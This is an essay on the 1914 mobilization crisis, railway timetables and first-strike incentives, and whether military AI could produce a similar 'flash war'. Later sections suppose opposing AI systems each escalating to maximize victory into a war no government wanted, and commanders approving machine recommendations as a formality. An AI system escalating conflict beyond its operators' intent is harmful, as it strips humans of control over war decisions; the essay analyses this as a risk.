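# Military AI and the mobilization trap of 1914: can faster decisions lock states into war?

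## Mobilization and the July crisis of 1914

The July crisis was the five weeks of diplomacy and military preparation between the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914 and the outbreak of the First World War at the start of August. For more than three weeks little happened in public. Between 23 July and 4 August, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Germany, France and Britain all went to war. The four continental powers called up mass armies and sent them to the frontiers by train, on schedules that their general staffs (the officers who draw up war plans) had revised for years.

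Scholars of international relations cite this crisis more readily than almost any other. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017), traces several of their standard ideas to it. These include inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts widen a conflict because nobody foresaw their effect on the opponent, and mobilization lock-in, in which leaders find it very hard to stop or reverse military preparations once they begin. People worried about military AI fear a new version of lock-in, driven by software instead of railways and unfolding in minutes instead of days. *New Light on 1914* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, shows that historians still dispute how far schedules, rather than choices, brought on the war, and Jervis doubts that any consensus among them will last. Historians disagree much less about how mobilization worked.

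### How an army mobilized

Mobilization meant calling up reservists and moving an army by a prepared schedule to the places where it would fight. It mattered because continental armies kept most of their soldiers at home. A conscript served two or three years in barracks, then went back to his farm or factory and stayed on the army's lists as a reservist. According to the magazine site HistoryNet, Germany had about 856,000 men under arms in peacetime and 4 million reservists, while Russia had more than 1.4 million under arms and 7.5 million reservists. Without reservists, a regiment was well short of its wartime strength.

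The government sent out the mobilization order by telegraph and poster. Each reservist then reported to a local depot, where his unit kept its uniforms, rifles and wagons, while officials requisitioned horses from farms and businesses. Meanwhile, troops who could move at once took up positions along the frontier to keep the enemy from disrupting the rest of the process. Once the regiments were full, they traveled by train to a concentration area, a district near the frontier where an army could unload, form up and start marching. Staff officers often used "mobilization" only for filling the regiments and called the train journey the "concentration", but in its wider sense "mobilization" covers both.

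The German figures are the fullest. Major F. During's *Strategic Movement by Rail in 1914*, published in abstract in 1935, lists 20,800 trains scheduled for the first twenty days of mobilization proper, carrying 2,070,000 men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of supplies. A separate set of 11,100 troop trains carried about 3,120,000 men and 860,000 horses to the concentration areas. The two totals overlap, since many reservists rode first to a depot and then to the front. Thirteen double-track lines toward the western frontier carried 660 trains a day, about fifty each. A full army corps, the standard large formation, needed around 140 trains, and most corps had twenty a day, so moving one took about a week.

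Planners scheduled even the stops at which soldiers watered the horses. A goods wagon took up to forty men or eight horses, and trains on the main lines averaged only 30 kilometres an hour, which left slack for delays, according to *Railroads Mobilization*, a web history of the German army. The timetable also had a four-hour gap every day for catching up. For the first two days the railways still ran on their peacetime timetable, with hundreds of extra trains added, and Major During thinks the system as a whole was under its worst strain then. The military timetable took over at midnight before the third day. Mobilization began on 2 August, and the fighting troops had finished unloading by 14 August, the thirteenth day. The supply units had finished by the sixteenth day.

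Figures for the other powers are rougher. France needed about 10,000 trains to mobilize and Britain about 1,000, according to *War by train timetable* by the popular historian Paul Ham, who takes the numbers from the historian David Stevenson. HistoryNet reports that French railways moved more than a million men and 400,000 horses to the frontiers over twenty days. Britain had only a small professional army to send, and French railways carried its 115,000 men onward from the Channel ports.

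Austria-Hungary had the weakest railways of the great continental powers. They could bring 153 trains a day to the deployment zones, against 260 or more for Russia, according to Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, and Austrian planners expected to fall steadily behind the Russians from the fifteenth day. HistoryNet gives 360 Russian trains a day, perhaps because it also counts the lines facing Germany. It estimates that by 1914 the Russian army could reach the front only three days after the German army. This is a magazine's estimate, but it is consistent with Ham's report that the Russian general staff aimed to have over a million men in position by the fifteenth day.

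### The railway race

A double-track railway line could carry twelve trains a day in 1870 and sixty by 1914, according to figures from the military historian Martin van Creveld that Bruno Derrick cites in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for Britain's National Archives. Each new line to a frontier let an army arrive sooner, and neighbouring states could count the lines. In 1870 France had four lines to the Franco-German border and Germany had nine. By 1913 France had sixteen and Germany had thirteen. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, concludes that railways quickened the rivalry between the two countries even if they did not lead directly to war.

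Russia's army reform of 1910 alarmed Berlin. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, argues that the land arms race after 1910 was mainly a contest in readiness, meaning how many trained men a state had and how soon it could field them. New weapons accounted for little of the extra spending. He considers the Russian reform the best candidate for the race's starting point. The reform tied units to territories so that they could reach wartime strength faster. It also pulled troops back from the western border, and Russia's deployment plan of that year was cautious and defensive, but German and Austrian staff officers still focused on the gain in speed.

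Russian planners adopted a much more aggressive war plan in 1912. In December 1913 Russia and France concluded a railway agreement that, by 1917 or 1918, would have brought Russian divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. According to Ham, it involved a loan of 2.5 billion francs for 5,330 kilometres of strategic track. On 7 July 1914, during the crisis, the Russian legislature gave final approval to a large expansion of the army, the "Great Programme". The German general staff believed that these changes threatened its own war plan, which counted on Russia being slow, and planned new eastern fortifications and trunk railways to keep it workable. The war began before either side had built much of this.

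### The German war plan and Liège

Germany faced an alliance of France to its west and Russia to its east. Its war plan was named after Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff until the end of 1905, and revised by his successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger. Oliver Stein (2021) explains the plan's logic in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*. Because of geography, a quick victory looked possible only in France, so nearly the whole army would go west first. It would march around the French border fortresses through neutral Belgium and destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilization. Meanwhile, a small force would hold off the Russians with Austrian help. Trains would then carry the victorious army east, though the general staff never worked out this second stage in detail.

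German officers also maintained an alternative schedule, which sent the main army east, until Moltke dropped it in 1913. From then on, as Stein notes, Germany could not in effect fight Russia without first attacking France through Belgium.

Moltke made another change that left Germany less time before it had to attack. Schlieffen had meant to march through the Netherlands as well as Belgium, but Moltke wanted the Dutch neutral so that a blockaded Germany could still trade through their ports. This left the invading armies a narrower corridor through the fortified Belgian city of Liège, a vital railway junction. As Van Evera (1984) explains in *The Cult of the Offensive*, the German army needed the city's tunnels and bridges intact and could get them only by surprise. Moltke had written before the war that the seizure was possible only if the attack came at once, "before the areas between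 the forts are fortified."

The German general staff therefore built the attack into the mobilization schedule. Six reinforced infantry brigades, with siege guns and engineers, unloaded near Aachen during the first three days, ahead of the ordinary traffic. The main concentration began only on the evening of the fifth day. For secrecy, the general staff gave the railway authorities only a few hours' notice. On the first day of mobilization other troops were already taking over the railways of neutral Luxembourg, and on the third, 4 August, German soldiers crossed into Belgium.

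None of the other powers had built an attack of this kind into the opening days. A Russian, French or Austrian mobilization ended with an army at its frontier, and its government could in principle leave it there. During the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, Russia kept 350,000 conscripts in service past their normal release, and by early 1913 nearly three quarters of a million men above the usual peacetime numbers were under arms across the continent, by Stevenson's count. No war between great powers followed, though this was only a partial alert and no great power had ordered general mobilization. The German plan of 1914, however, left hardly any interval between completing preparations and fighting, since German troops would be in Belgium before most of the army had boarded its trains.

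### From the ultimatum to the British declaration

- 23 July. Austria-Hungary, whose leaders held Serbian officials complicit in the archduke's murder, gave Serbia an ultimatum with 48 hours to reply. France's president and prime minister were away on a state visit to Russia and did not get home until 29 July, as the chronology of The Open University records.
- 25 July. Serbia accepted almost all the demands. Austria-Hungary broke off relations anyway. Russia and France began their first military precautions.
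- 26 July. Moltke drafted the demand that Belgium let German troops through, and the German government turned down British proposals for mediation, according to Rauchensteiner.
- 28 July. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Kaiser Wilhelm II, the German emperor, suggested that the Austrians halt in Belgrade, the Serbian capital.
- 29 July. Austrian guns shelled Belgrade. Russia ordered partial mobilization, and German leaders warned that Germany would mobilize in reply.
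- 30 July. A Berlin newspaper announced a German mobilization that had not happened, and officials denied it, as *On This Day*, a reprint of a wartime British chronology, records. Russia ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m.
- 31 July. Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilization. Germany declared a "state of danger of war", the step before mobilization, and sent ultimatums to Russia and France.
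- 1 August. The ultimatum to Russia expired at noon without an answer. France ordered mobilization at 3:40 p.m. and Germany at 5 p.m., and at 7:10 p.m. Germany declared war on Russia. The same day Wilhelm II asked Moltke to turn the whole army east, and Moltke refused.
- 2 August. German troops occupied Luxembourg, and Germany demanded passage through Belgium.
- 3 August. Belgium refused. Germany declared war on France.
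- 4 August. German troops entered Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany.

Russia's three steps are easy to confuse, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. Russia ordered the preparatory measures in a series of telegrams sent between 4 p.m. on 25 July and 3:26 a.m. on 26 July. The telegrams put into effect a scheme called the "Period Preparatory to War", which prepared the army to mobilize faster without calling up most of the reserves. The Russian government tried to hide the measures. The first reports reached Berlin early on 26 July, but German intelligence officers did not conclude that the measures were real until the afternoon of the 27th.

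The partial mobilization of 29 July applied only to forces facing Austria-Hungary, and Russian diplomats announced it openly in Vienna and Berlin. According to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*, the Russian generals had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone and had repeatedly told the government so. Tsar Nicholas II had signed two decrees on the morning of the 29th, one for partial and one for general mobilization, and he hesitated before letting the second go out.

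Russia's general mobilization on 30 July also called up the forces facing Germany. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to mobilize without any public announcement and apparently thought this possible. The next morning red call-up posters were on the streets of St Petersburg, and the German ambassador arrived at the foreign ministry holding one. According to Van Evera, rumours reached Berlin late on 30 July, firm confirmation came at 11:45 a.m. on the 31st, and Germany issued its preliminary order at 1 p.m., nineteen hours after the Russian order.

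### The vocabulary of a crisis

Crisis stability is the degree to which a crisis gives neither side a reason to strike or mobilize first. In July 1914 it was low, at least on paper. Germany could win a war on two fronts only by mobilizing faster than France and much faster than Russia. French and Russian planners knew this, since the German plan was, in Gavin's words, "an open secret". A government that thought war likely had good reason to act early rather than wait.

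States that mobilized early hoped to gain a first-move advantage, the real or perceived benefit of acting before an opponent. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his cabinet that once the Germans had begun calling up reservists, every 24 hours of French delay would mean losing ten to twelve miles of territory. He was seeking an order to mobilize, so he may have exaggerated the figure. German leaders differed on how urgent mobilization was. Moltke told the Austrians on 30 July that every hour of delay made things worse, while Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seemed content for German mobilization to start two or three days after Russia's, since it would still finish sooner.

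Van Evera argues that the advantage of mobilizing first depends on how long a state can keep its first steps secret, how far those steps change the balance of forces, and how much territory the changed balance would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, going first gains nothing. He finds that the powers noticed signs of most of each other's secret measures within about 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in a day or two, so the largest lead any power could have gained was two to four days. Many of the leaders he quotes thought one to three days would matter a great deal, so this lead was just big enough to tempt them.

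The same facts determine the decision window, the time between learning of a threat and the last moment at which a response is still possible. A minister who accepted Joffre's calculation that losses began with the first day's delay had almost no time, while one who agreed with Falkenhayn had two or three days to exchange telegrams.

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use a weapon or capability soon because it may be destroyed, blocked or outdated if held back. The clearest case from 1914 is the German plan to seize Liège. By waiting, the German army risked losing surprise, though not the six brigades assigned to the attack. Every day gave Belgian troops more time to dig in between the forts or prepare to blow up the bridges, which made the plan less likely to work. A German government that mobilized and then paused to negotiate would have given up the opening move of its only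 war plan.

Preemptive and preventive wars call for different remedies. In a preemptive war, a state strikes because its leaders believe an attack is imminent. In a preventive war, it fights now because they expect the balance of power to worsen over years. Van Evera extends "preemptive" to cover mobilizing first as well as striking first, and this broader definition is needed to describe 1914. Sazonov pressed for general mobilization on 30 July partly because he feared that Germany would otherwise complete its own preparations in secret, which was a preemptive motive even though Russia had not yet attacked anyone. Van Evera cautiously concludes that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure".

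The clearest example of preventive reasoning is a message that Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, sent to one of his ambassadors on 18 July. He wrote that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by weight of numbers. He did not want to start such a war, but if one came, Germany "ought not to shirk it." Better intelligence about Russian troop trains might have eased a leader's fear of an attack that week, but it would have done little to ease the fear of a stronger Russia in 1917.

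Similar questions of timing now arise in command, early warning and cyber operations. In command, officers use AI decision-support software that fuses data, identifies targets or proposes courses of action, while a person formally makes the decision. In early warning, AI systems search radar, satellite and communications data for signs that an opponent is preparing an attack or has already launched one, much as intelligence officers in Berlin pieced together reports of Russian telegrams and posters in 1914. In cyber operations, attackers use AI to find weaknesses in an opponent's networks and write code that exploits them, and defenders use it to find and fix them. Gavin compares cyber capabilities with railways, which mattered for the soldiers they delivered, and he expects cyber attacks to matter most in combination with conventional forces.

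## The case that timetables forced war and that AI could do the same

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave this view its best-known form in *War by Timetable* (1969), where he wrote that railway timetables "imposed" the First World War on the statesmen of Europe. He argued that the general staffs had meant their mobilization plans as a deterrent, since neighbours would be afraid to attack a state that could field its army quickly, and that when deterrence failed in July 1914, the same plans drew the powers into war.

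Staff officers had practical reasons for treating the schedule as fixed. A French mobilization involved nearly 3 million men, every unit had to catch a particular train at a particular hour, and one mistake could disrupt the rest. Nobody had tried these plans in practice. The National Archives' *Timetable to mobilisation* describes the strategists of 1914 as "prisoners to their own timetables".

The American historian Barbara Tuchman brought a similar story to a much larger public in *The Guns of August* (1962), where she wrote of "the pull of military schedules". Time's review, *The Trap of War*, quoted her description of Europe as "a heap of swords piled as delicately as jackstraws" (the game of pick-up sticks), so nobody could draw one without moving the others. President Kennedy gave a copy of the book to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, as a warning, according to an introduction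 to it on the site Biknotes. By then American strategists were already asking whether bombers and missiles could trap leaders as trains had.

Historians have argued over Taylor's phrase "war by timetable" ever since, and H-Diplo/ISSF (2017) still calls it a "vexed question". Political scientists have made the claim easier to defend by separating it into four conditions that could each make a crisis hard to stop. Governments believed that moving first would give them an advantage. Their military staffs had very few plans and could not easily change them. Each power's preparations gave the others a reason to prepare. And the civilians making the decisions often did not know what the plans involved.

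### The reward for moving first

In *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling (1966), an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, describes railways and army reserves as two pieces of machinery that together made mobilization hard to stop. He adds, "Worse: it was dangerous to stop." A government that halted its trains halfway would have had its army strung out along the lines while the enemy's army went on unloading. The steps a country took to prepare for war were the same ones it would take to start one. An enemy watching from across the border therefore could not tell a precaution from an attack, and alarm on one side increased alarm on the other.

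Schelling argues that the likelihood of war in a crisis depends on how much a state gains by "jumping the gun" and how much it loses by giving peace the benefit of the doubt. Both depend on geography as well as technology. He imagines the powers of 1914 with the same weapons, but on islands separated by a hundred miles of rough water. Defenders with good supply lines could have sunk the troopships at sea and fought the survivors on the beaches, so even a government that wanted war would have had to provoke its enemy into attacking first.

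An example with invented numbers shows how the reward for striking first works. Suppose a government values peace at 0, war after striking first at −80, and war after being struck at −100. If it strikes, it gets −80 for certain. If it waits, it gets −100 with probability *p*, the chance that the opponent attacks, and 0 otherwise, for an average of −100*p*. Striking first is therefore better only when the chance of being attacked exceeds 80 per cent. Now suppose a new weapon lets the side that strikes first do so much damage that it values the resulting war at −40. The threshold falls to 40 per cent. A leader who thinks the chance of an attack is 50 per cent will wait in the first case and strike in the second, although the opponent's intentions are the same in both.

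Mutual alarm makes this worse. Suppose two governments both have the 40 per cent threshold and both put the chance of attack at 30 per cent, so both wait. Then a false report raises one government's estimate to 38 per cent, and it puts its forces on alert without meaning to strike. The other government sees the alert, raises its own estimate to 45 per cent, and has a reason to attack. With a threshold of 80 per cent, both would have kept waiting despite the false report. This is why Schelling cared so much about submarines and buried missiles, which can survive a first blow. If the victim can still retaliate in full, striking first is nearly as bad as being struck, and both sides can wait when in doubt.

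This calculation leaves out politics, which sometimes gave governments a reason to mobilize second, or at least to seem to. France put off full mobilization until Germany had sent its ultimatums and so taken the blame. German leaders wanted Russia to look like the aggressor because they hoped this would keep Britain neutral.

Such a calculation also depends on beliefs, and Van Evera argues that in 1914 those beliefs were badly wrong. Many officers and civilians across Europe were convinced that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short and decisive, a view he calls the "cult of the offensive". The machine gun, barbed wire and the railway had in fact made defence stronger, as the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War had already shown. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a proof that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires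 once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets each minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference is 10,000. Foch ignored how many bullets would hit, and attackers crossing a field are easier to hit than defenders lying in a trench.

If a small lead in troops could win a great deal of ground, a lead of a day or two in mobilizing was worth having. Much of Van Evera's evidence that leaders thought this way is that they counted in days or fractions of days. Joffre gave the most precise estimate, ten to twelve miles of territory lost for each day of delay. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austrian chief of staff, thought every day "of far-reaching importance". Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official, wrote on 27 July that once Germany began, France could not delay its own mobilization "for even the fraction of a day". On 1 August the Prussian war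 ministry was reportedly indignant that Germany had lost a day by not mobilizing on 30 July.

Russian and German leaders also warned that falling behind could be disastrous. Nikolai Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, told Sazonov that Russia might lose the war "before we had time to unsheath our sword". The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told one of his ambassadors that if Germany fell behind, East Prussia, West Prussia and perhaps also Posen and Silesia would be at the Russians' mercy. By then his own chief of staff, Moltke, had told him in a memorandum on 29 July that Germany's military position was becoming less favourable "by the day" while France and Russia prepared (Moltke 1914, titled *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* in a modern edition).

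Much of this is advocacy, since Yanushkevich and Moltke, like Joffre, were trying to get a decision out of civilians. The governments' actions are stronger evidence. Russia, France and Germany tried to hide four of the five moves that Van Evera counts as the main preemptive steps of the crisis, which would have been pointless if nobody had valued a short lead. During the Balkan crisis of 1912, Russian intelligence had also failed to notice an Austrian mobilization in Galicia, on Russia's border, and Russian commanders were determined not to be caught out again.

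Falkenhayn is the exception in Van Evera's collection. He seemed content to mobilize two or three days after Russia, though he sounded more eager to go first on other occasions. In terms of the example, he lost almost nothing by going second, so moving first would have made sense only if he were nearly certain of an attack. If other leaders had shared his estimate, they would have had several days to exchange telegrams, even with the same railways. A Russian general could not easily have shared it, because Russia mobilized more slowly.

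### Plans without a smaller version

A leader who does not want to move first may still find that the only move available is a very large one. On 28 July the Russian government announced a mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone, but its generals had no plan for one. Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister, told the Tsar that the army would need a long time to recover before it could mobilize further, and Yanushkevich told Sazonov that once a partial mobilization had begun, a general one "could not be put into operation". The ministers could either back down completely or threaten Germany as well as Austria-Hungary, and on 30 July they chose the second.

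Wilhelm II faced the same obstacle on 1 August, when he asked Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that the Kaiser would get a disorganized mob of armed men without supplies.

The political scientist Jack Levy examined this kind of rigidity in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986). A routine is a fixed procedure that lets a large organization act together without fresh instructions for every person. Armies could not have moved millions of men without routines, but routines also limit what leaders can do in a crisis. Officers rehearse only a few plans, so ministers choose from a short list that somebody else drew up years earlier. Ministers who choose a plan get all of it, including steps that may look far more threatening abroad than the ministers intended.

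Van Evera suspects that the list was so short because Russian officers thought partial mobilization dangerous and left it unplanned to avoid giving civilians the option. German generals, and perhaps Russian ones too, exaggerated how hard a change would be. If so, the timetable was rigid partly because soldiers with strong views about strategy wanted it that way. Ham, who has no doubt that railways set off a race, writes that trains already on their way were difficult to stop, "though not technically impossible".

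Van Evera goes further and thinks that writers have exaggerated the role of Russia's inflexible plans. On his reading, Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. A well-prepared Russian plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone might therefore have changed nothing. On this view, the German plan, which included an attack on Liège in the first days, was the timetable that did most to turn mobilization into war.

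Schelling found a similar trap in the nuclear forces of his day. Bombers that took off on warning had to head straight for their targets, because loitering wasted fuel. If their commanders recalled them, they came back with tired crews and low tanks, less ready for war than before they left. A president who had launched them as a precaution would have had to choose between using them and being weaker than when the crisis started. Liquid-fuelled missiles could have created the same problem, since crews could not hold a fuelled missile ready indefinitely. Engineers solved this by switching to solid fuel, so design changes can remove this kind of rigidity.

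### One mobilization setting off the next

A day before Russia ordered general mobilization, Moltke sent Bethmann Hollweg a memorandum describing how an Austrian attack on Serbia would lead to a European war. Austria would face a large Russian force as well as the Serbian army, so it would have to mobilize the other half of its troops. That would make a clash with Russia inevitable, and Germany would have to mobilize to honour its alliance with Austria. Russia would then mobilize its remaining districts and announce that Germany was attacking it, which would bring in France under the Franco-Russian treaty. Moltke thought only a "last-minute miracle" could prevent the war, which he expected to destroy European civilization for decades.

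The forecast was very good, which is evidence against the view that foresight is enough to break such a chain. But Moltke was not neutral. In 1912 he had called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better", and in the memorandum he presented every German step as a forced reply to another state. He did not mention Liège, or that his own plan had Germany attacking France regardless of France's treaty obligations.

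Van Evera describes a less orderly spiral. Russia and France began military preparations on 25 July, and Germany responded with preliminary measures of its own. French and Russian officials noticed these, exaggerated them, and took further steps. Some German reports also exaggerated the Russian measures. The errors mostly overstated the threat, and each government acted on what it believed its rivals were doing.

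Allies found it hard to interrupt the process. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, later wrote that he could offer Sazonov only "pious hopes in general terms". He knew that if he asked Russia not to mobilize, it would answer that Germany was much readier for war and that delay was a tremendous risk. Van Evera's explanation is that Russia's war plans were entirely offensive, so Britain had no purely defensive measure to recommend instead.

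### Ministers who did not know the plans

Schelling quotes the military historian Michael Howard on the "bland ignorance among national leaders" in 1914 about the mobilization systems they relied on. According to Van Evera, the German army kept the planned attack on Liège so secret that Bethmann Hollweg, Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, and possibly the Kaiser did not know of it. Sazonov gathered from German officials that German mobilization would not mean war. British ministers thought the same, and spent the last days of peace on mediation schemes that depended on talks continuing after the armies had mobilized. Had they known that German mobilization meant war, they would have had a strong reason to press Russia before 30 July.

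The ministers' ignorance of military plans followed from the advantage of moving first. Surprise at Liège would help only if the Belgians did not expect it, and the secret was safer if fewer people knew. Van Evera judges the ministers less harshly than most historians do. Critics blame Sazonov for his weak grasp of military detail on 28 July, but no Russian civilian had thought about those details five days earlier. Schelling expected leaders in his own time to be similarly unprepared, because every leader on the brink of war is inexperienced at it.

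### From the flash crash to a flash war

Writers who fear that AI could cause a repeat of 1914 often take a stock-market accident as their model. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed, and most recovered within about half an hour. That September, the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released the final findings of the official account, the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

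The flash crash began with an investment firm's ordinary decision to protect itself against a fall in share prices, on a day when worry about European debt had already unsettled the markets. The firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the summary of the findings in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within twenty minutes. The firm had earlier made a sale of that size partly by hand, which took more than five hours.

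High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. In one fourteen-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading counted as volume, so the selling program sped up. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, until an automatic five-second halt gave buyers time to return. The regulators concluded, in a passage that Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints, that interactions between such programs can "quickly erode liquidity", the supply of people willing to trade near the current price.

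Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, used the crash in *Army of None* (2018) as a model for a possible "flash war", in which automated military systems react to one another and escalate a conflict rapidly. Armies keep their software secret, so neither side could test its systems against the other's, and no outside body could halt both sides the way an exchange can halt trading. In *AI and the Bomb* (2023), the political scientist James Johnson imagines a flash war in which the United States and China fight over Taiwan with nuclear weapons for only hours. Neither government can explain the war afterwards, although neither had used fully autonomous weapons.

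Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, blame the crash mainly on high-frequency traders. In the regulators' account, a person first chose to make one large sale, and fast programs then amplified the damage. The regulators' version makes the crash a better match for 1914, when Austria-Hungary's leaders chose to send an ultimatum before any railway timetable mattered. It also means a flash war would probably need a quarrel to start it.

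Brown, Gould and Hamilton explain how software might keep escalating a conflict by comparing two opposing systems, each built to maximize its own side's chance of winning, to players in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Both systems could calculate that escalating is the best next move, and the result could still be a wider war that neither government wanted. The argument is an analogy that has not been tested on any military system, and it assumes that the designers gave the software no goal beyond winning the battle.

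AI could increase the reward for moving first in two ways. First, it could speed up decisions. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses the prediction by Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, that algorithms will push combat to "machine speed". A force that decides faster may win more individual fights, and the advantage could add up over a campaign. A nuclear state that feared a disarming attack might then put its weapons on higher alert, let field commanders launch without asking, automate parts of the launch process or adopt a doctrine of striking first. Second, AI could improve surveillance, which would increase the reward for moving first if it could find the missile launchers and submarines that let a state retaliate.

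Horowitz and colleagues doubt that surveillance will get that far. An attacker would have to find and hit nearly every launcher and submarine at about the same time, and a single surviving warhead could destroy a city. But they add that a government might wrongly believe its forces were vulnerable and act on that belief. The generals Van Evera describes likewise acted on a mistaken belief in the power of the offensive. In the worked example, a leader who puts the loss from the first blow at 40 will use a 40 per cent threshold, even if that figure is wrong.

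AI could also create a motive for preventive war that depends little on how fast leaders make decisions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a state that expects AI to give a rival lasting military dominance has a reason to attack before that happens. Moltke and Jagow reasoned this way about the army they expected Russia to have by 1917.

The comparison is weaker on rigid plans. Brown, Gould and Hamilton expect AI tools to replace the static, flow-chart-like plans that armies use now, and to adjust as the enemy acts. An AI planner that could have produced a workable partial mobilization overnight would have given Sazonov a choice he lacked. Rigidity could return through instructions given in advance, because a rule that lets a weapon respond without human approval is set in peacetime, before anyone knows what the crisis will look like. Horowitz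 and colleagues also worry about weapons that governments cannot recall. Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo Poseidon would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, and if Moscow could not recall it, diplomats would have to negotiate while a nuclear strike was on its way.

Ignorance of the plans is the part of the 1914 case that applies most easily to AI. Leaders would have little evidence of how a warning or advisory system performs in a real crisis, much as the staffs of 1914 had never run their timetables in earnest. Years of good performance in peacetime could make this worse by encouraging what Horowitz and colleagues call automation bias, the habit of surrendering one's own judgment to a machine. Brown, Gould and Hamilton describe a commander whose system reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the land that joins Poland to Lithuania, and offers several responses.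 The commander still gives the order, but has only minutes to act and cannot check the report first, so the approval is a formality.

The risk depends on how much authority governments give to machines. The trading programs of 2010 could cause a crash because their owners let them buy and sell without human approval. A flash war in the strict sense would require states to give weapons the same freedom. Horowitz and colleagues expect the most willing states to be those that fear their forces would not survive a first strike, because they have the most to gain from a faster reply.

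## The case that leaders chose war and that the railway analogy misleads

Many historians reject Taylor's and Tuchman's picture of statesmen carried along by railway schedules, because no troop train left until a government had made a decision, and the people who decided had a fair idea of where it might lead. One of them, Marc Trachtenberg, argues in the forum published by Jervis and colleagues that accounts of leaders overwhelmed by military machinery have always appealed to readers partly because they let politicians in every country "off the hook."

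### What the Russian government knew

Trachtenberg's main evidence comes from two meetings of the Russian government on 24 and 25 July, within two days of the Austrian ultimatum to Serbia. Austria-Hungary had not yet declared war, and no great power had begun to mobilize. The most influential minister argued that Germany had to see that Russia had "come to the end of the concessions." The government decided to stand by Serbia even if that meant war. It also approved the secret measures of the "Period Preparatory to War", five days before it ordered general mobilization.

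Trachtenberg infers from the secrecy of these measures that the ministers knew they were risky, since Russia could otherwise have taken them openly. The Russians also understood that each day of their preparation pushed German leaders toward either splitting their army or attacking soon. According to Turner's *Russian Mobilization 1914*, the Russian general staff's knowledge of the German plan strongly influenced its actions.

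Other documents support the inference. A Russian military paper of November 1912 recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm an enemy's fears while preparations went ahead. On 29 July 1914 Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day the French government urged Russia to announce that it was slowing its preparations for the sake of peace, while continuing them. General Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that after 24 July the war was "already a decided thing". Trachtenberg thinks this probably goes too far. But he agrees with Christopher Clark, whose *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) is the best-known recent history of the crisis, that the two meetings made a European war much more likely.

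The secrecy is good evidence that Russian leaders knew the danger. It is weaker evidence that timing did not matter to them, since Van Evera uses the same concealment to show how much governments valued a lead of a day or two. A government may hide its preparations both to gain a head start and because it fears how the other side would react.

Trachtenberg also finds that no government gave much thought during the crisis to the terms of a settlement that would satisfy Austria-Hungary while preserving Serbia's sovereignty. On 27 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that the powers should build "a golden bridge for Austria", but at about the same time he cabled his ambassador in Paris that he would reject any French pressure for moderation. German leaders kept hoping for a war confined to the Balkans because they thought Russia was bluffing. Grey began making his most useful offers only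 on 29 July. Lack of time explains some of this, but the governments had spent most of July without working on a settlement.

His last argument is that military measures were part of diplomacy. He finds it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilization cut short talks that might have succeeded, but he argues that the talks had become serious only because war had become likely. Bethmann Hollweg, for instance, pressed Vienna to accept mediation only after he learned of Russia's partial mobilization. Military preparations can persuade an opponent that a state is not bluffing, so that he looks for a compromise. They can also persuade him that the state is a lasting enemy and that he had better fight it now. Nobody can know beforehand which effect will be stronger. On this account, ministers used the generals' schedules to put pressure on each other and accepted the danger that came with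 it.

### Who wanted the war

Historians who think leaders chose the war disagree sharply about which leaders were responsible. The modern argument began with the German historian Fritz Fischer, whose books of 1961 and 1969 put the main responsibility on Berlin. He claimed that German leaders decided on war in principle at a meeting on 8 December 1912, later nicknamed the "War Council", but postponed it because the navy was not ready. In his view, Russia's mobilization in July 1914 was only a pretext. The German generals wanted to start at once, but the civilians held them back so that Russia would move first and take the blame. He thought Germany would have gone to war even without the Russian order.

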